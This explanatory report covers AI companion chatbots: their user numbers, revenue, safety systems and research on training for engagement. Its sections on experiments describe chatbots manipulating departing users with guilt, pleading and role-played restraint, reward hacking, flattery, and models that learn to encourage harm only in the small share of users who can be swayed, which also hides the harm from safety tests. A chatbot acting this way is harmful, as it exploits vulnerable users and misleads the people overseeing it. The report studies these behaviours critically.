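# Safety and engagement in AI companion chatbots with large, fast-growing user bases

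## What companion chatbots are, how they earn money and how many people use them

A companion chatbot is a chatbot marketed or designed for friendship, romance, emotional support or role-play with a lasting character. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its replies. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is sold for many tasks, from homework to programming, though some people also use it for company. The two kinds may run on similar models, but a companion app adds a name, a face, a personality, some memory of earlier conversations and often a declared relationship, such as friend, girlfriend or mentor.

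A few terms are central to the safety debate about these products. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes or conversation length. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as 30 days. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm to users. A vulnerable user is someone at higher risk of harm from the product, such as a child or a person in a mental health crisis. Emotional reliance is a harm in which a user depends on a chatbot for support to the detriment of their other relationships, duties or wellbeing.

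On Character.AI, the best-known character app, a user typically starts by picking a character that another user has built, such as Raiden Shogun from the video game *Genshin Impact*. Chats with that character once ran to hundreds of millions of messages, according to Liu (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产* ("An AI star company files for bankruptcy"). A greeting written by the character's creator appears, the user types a line, and the model answers in character. The user can rate the answer from one to four stars. Role-play has no natural stopping point, unlike asking an assistant to fix a spreadsheet, where the user leaves once the spreadsheet works.

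For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) recorded longer sessions on Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion. They opened paid accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and had a second language model play the user. The conversations began with 40 exchanges of getting acquainted (childhood, work, friends, hobbies), then moved to a difficult subject for up to 15 turns. Replika's replies averaged 38 words, about the length of the messages it received. An emotion classifier labelled 39.8% of the replies as mainly curious and 20.7% as mainly caring, while disapproval was nearly absent. Juneja and Lomidze read the curiosity as a strategy to draw the user out and sustain engagement. The simulated users all had serious troubles, so the percentages may not hold for small talk.

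### The main services and their users

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017. The free version offers a friend, and paying users can have a partner or spouse. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021 as a platform where users build characters and publish them. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but the app will keep running under a new owner, according to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Chai, also founded in 2021, lets people swipe through a feed of user-made characters. Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is another app for chatting with characters. Nomi sells companions and emphasizes their long memory. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok app in 2025, and Meta offers AI characters, some made by users, inside its social and messaging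 apps.

The sources for user counts vary in quality. The best is a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court by Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, which Rijo (2026) examines in detail in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Chai's figures come from the company itself, in a podcast interview with its founder, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU* (daily active users), and in a funding notice, Chai Research's *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT*. Talkie's figure is an outside tracker's estimate, reported in a Chinese market review, *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026) ("Analysis of the overseas AI app market in July"). The table also includes ChatGPT for scale, using TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

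| Service | Figure | What it counts | Date | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | over 30 million | monthly users | July 2026 | estimate by the tracker aicpb.com, in *7月海外AI应用市场分析* |
| Character.AI | about 12 million | monthly users | October 2026 | chief executive under oath, in Rijo |
| Chai | over 10 million | "users", with no period given | 2025 | Chai Research |
| Chai | over 1.4 million | daily users | January 2025 | the company, in Latent Space |
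| Replika | 30.7 million | downloads | 2025 | second-hand figure in Juneja and Lomidze |
| Replika | about 542,000 | monthly users | 2025 | second-hand figure in Juneja and Lomidze |
| ChatGPT | 1 billion | monthly app users | June 2026 | estimate by Sensor Tower, in TechSpot |

Nomi is missing because no reliable user figure is available. xAI's and Meta's companions are missing because they are part of much larger apps, whose total user counts would not show how many people talk to the characters. ChatGPT presents the same problem on a larger scale. If only 1% of its users came mainly for company, that would be 10 million people, close to Character.AI's total monthly users.

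User numbers for companion chatbots vary widely depending on what is counted. Replika's monthly users amount to less than 2% of its downloads. For Character.AI, the lowest figure is the 12 million monthly users. The bankruptcy sale covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Rijo cites another court filing that gives about 163 million current and past users. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), in a complaint against the company, put visitors to its website at over 180 million a month, fifteen times the lowest figure. Downloads and lifetime totals can only go up, so they are poor evidence of growth, and they overstate how many people are exposed to a product now.

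Growth has been uneven. Replika's lifetime user total rose from 2 million in January 2018 to 10 million in January 2023 and passed 40 million in 2025. Chai reports growing from 1 million users in early 2022 to over 10 million in 2025. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and the Kentucky complaint still gave a figure of over 20 million in January 2026. The 12 million in the October declaration is therefore a steep fall.

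Average time on Character.AI, by contrast, rose. Liu gives 75 minutes a day, citing Karandeep Anand, a former chief executive, while the figure in the declaration is about 120. This does not show that the typical user now stays longer, because the average would also rise if light users left first and nobody changed their habits. Rijo also notes that the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s from late 2025, and that the filing does not specify whether its averages date from before or after that change.

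### Where the money comes from

Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The money comes from subscriptions, advertising and paid extras, and each makes a somewhat different kind of use profitable.

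Companies that sell subscriptions earn more from each subscriber who stays longer. Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month and includes features such as voice calls with characters. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays 20 months and pays about $200. If 10% cancel, the average drops to 10 months and $100. A subscriber who chats four hours a day pays the same as one who chats briefly twice a week and costs far more to serve, so long sessions help the company only to the extent that heavy users are more likely to renew.

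Advertising ties revenue directly to time spent in the app, because a longer session has room for more advertisements. It also earns money from users who never subscribe, which is nearly all of them. Character.AI's subscription revenue in August 2026 was $2.8 million. At the full monthly price, that would be about 280,000 subscribers, a little over 2% of its monthly users. The company began showing advertisements in the app in mid-2025. According to Rijo, its advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026, close to half of all revenue.

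Paid extras are one-off purchases inside the app, and they can tie spending to the user's relationship with a character. Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), a Chinese business article, analyzes a life-simulation app called Enjoy-AI Town. Users spend one currency, coins, on food and gifts that raise a character's intimacy level. A second currency, hearts, unlocks story chapters, and a subscription makes relationships advance faster. The app took in $3.0 million in the 30 days to November 28, 2026, nearly five times the previous period's revenue, while downloads rose by 74%. Revenue kept rising after the company made free coins harder to earn in August. A virtual gift is worth buying only if the user cares how the character responds, so this income depends more on attachment than on time spent in the app.

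Investors also funded these companies for several years. Character.AI raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in March 2023, when it could report 2 billion messages from users, half of them sent in the preceding month. Liu writes that Anand later conceded the company had not prioritized revenue before 2025. In those years, engagement helped raise money from investors, whether or not it brought in enough revenue to cover its costs.

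Those costs are unusual for a consumer app. A social network can show one stored post to a million people for almost nothing, but a chatbot's operator has to run the model for every reply. Each run processes the recent conversation as well as the new message, so each message costs more in a long chat with a long memory. Character.AI handled over 1 billion queries a day, according to Sacra's investor research report *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, and engineers halved the cost per token (a word or piece of a word) in January 2026. The company still spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. That is about 58 cents a month for each of its 12 million monthly users, before any salaries or legal fees, compared with revenue of 44 cents per user in August.

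Companion chatbot companies have an incentive to hold people's attention, but its strength depends on how a service charges. A long conversation with a user who neither subscribes nor sees advertisements loses money, so the common claim that these companies profit from every extra minute is too simple. Sacra notes that Chai keeps its costs down partly by using smaller models of its own, though Chai said it would spend its latest investment on doubling the computing power per user.

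### What a safety system consists of

The same calculation applies to safeguards, some of which run on every message. A full safety system has seven parts, listed here in the order a message passes through them, though not every service has all seven.

1. Age assurance comes before the first message. It covers any method of checking or estimating a user's age, from a self-declared birth date to an identity document. The expense rises with new accounts, not with messages. It can cut use sharply, since it turns away children and also adults who would rather not show a document to a romance app.

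2. An input filter is a small model that sorts each incoming message by risk, for instance by looking for signs of suicidal intent. It runs every time, so its cost rises in step with use. Users notice it only when it blocks something, and a false alarm in the middle of a story is an annoyance.

3. Model training shapes how the chatbot itself responds: what it refuses, when it drops the role, whether it challenges a harmful plan. Developers pay for this once per version of the model, however many people use it. The effect on engagement may be large, because training changes the character's manner everywhere. When Character.AI tightened its moderation in late 2024, some users complained that the characters had lost their personality. Juneja and Lomidze met a version of the problem in their own work: they tried seven models for the part of the simulated user and chose one partly because it could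 keep up the role without breaking off for safety reasons.

4. An output filter checks the drafted reply before the user sees it. This is another cost on every message, and a rejected draft means paying for a second one. Replies that vanish or arrive late also break the fiction.

5. A crisis referral directs a person at risk to a helpline, a clinician or another human being. Displaying a helpline number costs next to nothing. Connecting the user to a trained person costs money each time. A referral that works may well end the session, which is the point of it.

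6. User reports let people flag a reply or, on platforms with user-made characters, a whole character. The button is cheap, but the number of reports grows with use and somebody has to read them. Engagement suffers when a report leads the company to remove a popular character.

7. Human review is the work of trust and safety staff, the moderators, engineers and policy workers who find and handle harmful use. It is the hardest cost to shrink, because a moderator's hour does not get cheaper with better chips. Some users may also confide less if they know that an employee could read the conversation.

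If Character.AI added a filter that needed one-twentieth of the computing power it already used, the filter would cost roughly $350,000 a month, or nearly 7% of the company's August revenue. A profitable company could easily afford that, but the decision is harder for a company losing $8–9 million a month, even though the added cost would be small compared with the loss.

### Three ways growth and safety can conflict, or fail to

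Whether these companies put growth ahead of safety is too broad a question to answer with one kind of evidence. A safeguard may reduce engagement, cost money, or do neither.

When a safeguard is said to reduce engagement, the best evidence is an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Companies run these tests constantly but seldom publish them. Comparing usage before and after a restriction gives weaker evidence, because prices, competitors and publicity also change in the same months. When a safeguard is said to cost money, the evidence is in the company's accounts and staffing, which show what the safeguard costs per message or per user and what the company could afford.

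If a chatbot fails to show a helpline number to someone who has plainly described a crisis, concerns about losing user time or raising computing bills do little to explain the failure. The company may not have tested for it, or may have known about it and not fixed it. Safety tests can establish that the failure exists, but only internal documents, or answers given under legal compulsion, can show what the company knew.

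The same measure can lose money for one company and save it for another, depending on how they earn revenue. In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a notice that appears after an hour of continuous use. An app funded by advertising loses revenue whenever a user heeds such a notice, while an app funded by subscriptions saves money if the user logs off and still renews at the end of the month.

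## Experiments and theory on training chatbots for engagement

Chai published some of its A/B tests. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explained how the company had tuned its chatbot to keep people talking, and measured the effect on its own users. They wrote that the critical thing to optimize in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is.

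### How Chai trained for engagement

Chai started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then added a second, smaller model to choose among its replies.

1. They labelled past replies by what users did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send another message (two messages, in a later version) and as not engaging if the conversation ended there. Nobody had to read or grade anything. The researchers also tried labels from the retry button, which lets a user ask for a different reply, and from star ratings.

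2. They used these labels to train a reward model, which is a model that scores replies. It read the recent conversation and a draft reply, then estimated the probability that the draft would earn the "engaging" label. The training data came from a set of 50 million partial conversations.

3. During a live chat, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies to each message.

4. The reward model scored all four, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

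GPT-J stayed the same throughout, so any effect came from the selection of replies. Raising the number of candidates from four to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it also quadrupled the computation needed for each reply. Chai stayed with four, partly because one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

For the A/B tests, the app randomly gave some users the plain chatbot and others the same chatbot with a reward model. The researchers counted messages per conversation over at least 12 hours. If a new reward model beat the previous best, they ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and recorded who came back over the next 30 days. One month-long test compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

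| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so a 30% rise in retention might mean that 13 users in 100 were still using the chatbot after a month instead of 10, or 39 instead of 30. The abstract gives a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the tables is about 51%.

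Chai measured length, retries, ratings and retention, but not loneliness, mood or what happened to users in distress. The tests are good evidence that a company can hold people's attention by training on their behavior, but they do not show whether users were better or worse off as a result.

Chai has since replaced GPT-J, which was already a small model in 2023, and much of the experiment's method, but its goal has changed less. In a later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), the company still judged chatbots by retention and engagement. By January 2025, according to Latent Space, Chai had cut its testing cycle from three or four weeks to three or four hours and was deploying more than 100 models a week. Tests this short can detect longer conversations but not a dependence that takes months to develop.

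In a June 2025 press release, Chai said newer techniques, including some that alter the chatbot itself, had made conversations more engaging and improved 30-day retention. In another release, Chai (2026) announced a cluster of more than 5,000 processors for further training and said it aimed to balance fluid conversation with safety guardrails. This is a change in stated priorities, but a press release is much weaker evidence than the 2023 A/B tests.

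Meta has published newer results from a far larger service. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained its main reward model on paid annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. Other models predicted user behavior, including whether the user would write again within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

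The exception was version 12, whose scores from one reward model rose sharply while real use fell by 2.9%. This is reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Nie and colleagues also concluded that signals from users were unsuitable as a direct training target. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model trained to get them becomes flattering. The researchers used these signals only to help select training examples.

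Meta required each version to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The training also made the characters less likely to refuse harmless requests or to lecture, which most users would welcome. But Nie and colleagues list no measure of how a character treats someone in crisis among their reply measures, which include refusals, emojis and preachy tone.

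### How a reward can favor a clinging reply

If a user closes the app to call a helpline, Chai's simplest labelling rule gives the crisis referral the same label as a reply so dull that the user gave up, because the conversation ended in both cases.

In this invented example, a chatbot has drafted three replies to a user who writes that they cannot cope. The first column of numbers is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the user will continue the conversation. The second is a harm score between 0 and 1 from a separate safety model. For each reply, the app multiplies the harm score by a weight *w* and subtracts the result from that chance. It then sends the reply with the highest total.

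| Draft reply | Chance of continuing | Harm score | Total if *w* = 0 | Total if *w* = 0.3 | Total if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinging: begs the user to stay because nobody else understands them | 0.90 | 0.8 | **0.90** | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Sympathetic: asks what happened but does not mention help | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.40 |
| Crisis referral: urges the user to call a helpline now | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

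With no penalty, the app sends the clinging reply, even if nobody at the company wants this or knows about it. It sends the sympathetic reply when the penalty's weight is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the referral when the weight is above 0.5.

Someone at the company has to choose that weight, because it depends on a judgment about what matters, which data on user behavior cannot supply. A weight of 0.5 means the company will give up five percentage points of continued conversation to lower the harm score by 0.1. If the company instead chooses the weight that does best in an A/B test on conversation length, it will choose zero.

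The penalty also depends on the safety model's accuracy. Clinging replies contain no threats or obscenities, so a safety model might well give this one a harm score of 0.1 instead of 0.8. The weight would then have to exceed 3 for the referral to score higher than the clinging reply. Even a large weight won't lead to a referral if the chatbot never drafts one.

A company can avoid some of this with a fixed rule, for example that a message with signs of suicidal intent always gets a crisis referral, even if another reply would score higher on engagement. Someone still has to decide how strong the signs must be.

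Meta trained versions of its general-purpose assistant with different weights on earning "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to replies, and tested them on real users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Every version had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on "Love" reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But Meta's offline scores for helpfulness fell by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger, and its safety scores fell with both. The goals conflict partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is correct. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out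 of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

The version with the largest weight on hearts also kept saying goodbye, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart on the last message of a chat, so training rewarded farewells. Optimizing for a user signal does not always produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations, and the effect depends heavily on the details of the signal.

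### When only a few users can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce harmful behavior that affects only a small minority of users, which would be harder to notice than behavior that affects everyone. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to give more replies like the approved ones.

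In one setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, about temptations such as drug use or violence. When all of them approved of encouragement to act on these temptations, the chatbot began giving it within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the population more realistic by making only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

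This happens because the 2% approve of encouragement and the 98% don't, so the highest-scoring chatbot is one that can tell the two groups apart. In the experiment, it could do so from background descriptions, which portrayed gameable users as gullible or overdependent and the rest as independent. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. A companion app with a long memory would have plenty of similar clues.

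Two remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on public safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more. But in a different setting, where the chatbot had been lying about failed travel bookings, it stopped lying after this filtering and began to talk users out of booking instead. Public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests) showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

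The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The researchers decided which of them would reward harmful replies, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues answer that their result requires only a small minority of real users to give feedback this way, which seems plausible. They found similar increases in harmful behavior in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators.

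The later experiment by Han and colleagues with real users confirms that training for approval can weaken safety and produce reward hacking in a live product. It did not compare how the chatbot treated vulnerable users with how it treated everyone else, so it does not confirm or refute the finding about the 2%.

### Replies to goodbyes

Goodbyes are a good place to check whether a chatbot tries to keep users talking, because the user has just said they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share sometimes exceeded half in long conversations.

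They then audited six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies. Manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints of something the user would miss, claims that the chatbot would suffer, and role-played physical restraint.

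PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave none.

The audit cannot show why the apps behaved as they did. Training for engagement is one possible explanation, but Chai had published its efforts to optimize engagement and still had the lowest rate of the five. The behavior could also come from the personalities that users write for their characters, or from training on fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay.

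De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and the participant could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these endings and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

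| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

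All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The published headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, matches the number of messages. Time spent chatting rose at most about sixfold, an increase of less than a minute and a half.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use in any condition. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they protested briefly. Among 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

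The pleading and the restraint made people much more inclined to abandon the app. The hint held people longest without having that effect. A company that watches its retention figures would therefore have reason to remove the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but neither is much like a relationship of several months. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that these tactics should work better on people who are already attached to a companion, since they have more at stake when it seems distressed. The intentions to quit came from people imagining an app they had never used, so they may not predict what real users would do.

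### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI runs safety tests and reviews the results, but one of its training changes still went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it later withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

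The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal can weaken existing ones by reducing their share of the total weight. With Meta's weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, for example, a new signal with a weight of 0.3 would cut safety's share from 30% to 23%.

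Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users who tried it in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. Managers decided that the favorable results outweighed the testers' concerns and launched the update.

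By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company then promised to test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

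The added reward was for approval rather than time spent, so OpenAI was not training ChatGPT to hold people longer. The case is still relevant because companion companies rely on the same kind of A/B test. Such a test detects only what it measures, and flattery scores well on approval. OpenAI caught the problem within days because so many people noticed it. A change that affected only 2% of users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, could have lasted much longer.

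### Harmful traits and their possible causes

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, ask what kinds of companion these pressures might produce. They analyze four traits in detail:

- Relationships with a companion have no natural endpoint, since it does not age or move away.
- The company can shut the product down and end the relationship against the user's will.
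- The companion may show high attachment anxiety, acting as if it feared abandonment.
- It may make users feel protective, as though they were responsible for its welfare.

For each trait, they link possible causes to possible harms, such as less autonomy or poorer relationships with other people. One of the eight causes they consider is "misaligned optimization objectives", which include training for engagement. Others include commercial incentives, training data in which characters already behave this way, and the wish to make companions believable.

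Optimization explains some of these traits better than others. Rewarding continued conversation does not reward a good ending, and both anxiety and protectiveness make it harder to leave. Some Replika users have described feeling guilty at the thought of deleting a companion or leaving it idle. Optimization cannot explain shutdowns, because a company that closes its product loses all its engagement.

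Knox and colleagues say that most of these causal links are speculative. They gathered traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and included any they found plausibly harmful. The experiments on goodbyes support only one of the links, that a chatbot's clinging delays the user's departure. There is still no evidence that engagement training causes clinging in commercial apps.

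Their definition of harm is still useful. They compare the user's life with what it would be like without the companion and with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely person may be better off with a chatbot that pressures them to stay than with no companion, but worse off than with one that lets them leave easily. Companion products can also give users a happier way to stop. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, eventually found a partner and left home.

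*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) goes further and treats attachment as a predictable result of building systems for warmth, responsiveness and continued use. On this view, whether a company could foresee that its chatbot would be sycophantic, and acted on it, matters far more than whether it intended the sycophancy. After April 2025, a developer would find it hard to argue that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

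### Whether engagement is a sign of benefit

People also return to things that are good for them, and a company that mistreats its users might lose them. There is evidence for both. In Chai's month-long test, the reward model designed only to keep conversations going produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention. The one designed to avoid replies users wanted to replace barely lengthened chats, but its retention gain was twice as large. People seem to have come back more for better replies than for longer sessions. Meta's version 12 lost engagement when it was trained too aggressively, and chatbots' most coercive goodbyes made people want to quit.

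Companions may also help the people who use them most. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative goodbyes, cite earlier research in which companions relieved loneliness. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Some of them may have used AI heavily to cope with problems they already had.

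High engagement doesn't prove harm, but it is weak evidence of benefit, because people who are dependent on an app also come back every day. A chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say kept people chatting six times as long. The hint didn't make them enjoy the chat more or want to leave the app, so it would look like a success if judged by session length and intention to quit.

Retention is an even weaker check when the harm falls on a small group. If a new reward model hurt 2% of users so badly that they all quit, and those users had been about as likely to stay as anyone else, total retention would fall by about 2%. Chai's estimate of a 30.3% gain had an uncertainty of 4.5 percentage points either way, so the loss would be too small to notice, and the company would still have a strong commercial reason to adopt the model.

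## How a growing user base multiplies rare harms

On a service with 10 million users, a problem that affects one user in a thousand affects 10,000 people. A short formula estimates how many of them the safeguards fail to notice:

*expected missed cases = users × share at risk × (1 − detection rate)*

"Users" are the people active in a given week. The share at risk is the fraction of them who show signs of a particular danger that week, such as planning suicide. The detection rate is the fraction of those at-risk users whom the safeguards detect and respond to, for instance with a crisis referral. All three numbers have to cover the same period and use the same definition of risk.

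Most companies publish some count of users, but figures for the share of users at risk and the share of cases that safeguards miss are much harder to find. OpenAI has estimated the share of ChatGPT users at risk. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a classifier that scans chats with its assistant Claude for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and triggers a banner with helplines, but gives no figure for how many cases the classifier misses. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists missed and late alerts to parents among the things OpenAI has not disclosed.

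### How many ChatGPT users show signs of risk

OpenAI published the best-known estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The head counts in the last column are based on 800 million weekly users, the total that chief executive Sam Altman announced that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
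|---|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

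OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to estimate how common such conversations were in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis that could change materially. When the shares are this small, slight detection errors matter a great deal. Suppose 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and the system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. The measured share would be 0.15%, and a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. If the system instead made no false alarms but found only half the real cases, the same measured share would mean a true share of 0.30%. OpenAI said it had to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, but it did not report the rate of false positives or of missed cases.

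ABC7 News also reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time, which would mean 108,000 failures a week. That figure seems to come from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, in which 91% of the model's replies met OpenAI's standards. OpenAI picked cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The 91% is therefore not a detection rate and should not be used in the formula.

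A newer figure comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. For *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations from September and December 2025 and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. With only six cases, the true share could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.2%. The figure is a share of conversations rather than weekly users, and people open Ash because they want help with their mental health.

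### A worked example

A hypothetical service has one million weekly users, of whom 0.15% are at risk. Its safeguards detect 90% of those people and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. The table shows a week at that size, then a week at triple the size, with and without better detection.

| | 1 million users | 3 million users | 3 million users, better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 96.7% |
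| People at risk | 1,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Found | 1,350 | 4,050 | 4,350 |
| Missed | 150 | 450 | 150 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 29,955 | 29,955 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 12% | 12% | 13% |

The detector is right about 99% of the people who are not at risk, but the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber everyone in danger, so only about one alarm in eight is real.

To keep the number of missed cases steady while its user base triples, a company has to cut its miss rate to a third, for example from 10% to 3.3%. Chai's reported growth from 1 million users to over 10 million would require a cut to a tenth, from 10% to 1%. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 changes reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic, which would almost offset a tripling of users. But it did not publish the starting rate, and the next tripling would require another cut that is proportionally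 just as large.

One way to get there is to add a second safeguard that works differently from the first. If it caught two thirds of what the first one missed, detection would rise from 90% to 96.7%. Ash has two such layers: a classifier that screens for signs of suicide and self-harm, and the chatbot's own training in how to respond. In an audit of 20,000 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues confirmed that the classifier had missed such signs in 80. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Most of the authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Clinicians also mainly read conversations that another language model had flagged, so the audit could have overlooked cases that both the classifier and that model missed. A companion playing a fictional character may be a weaker second layer than a chatbot built for mental health support, like Ash.

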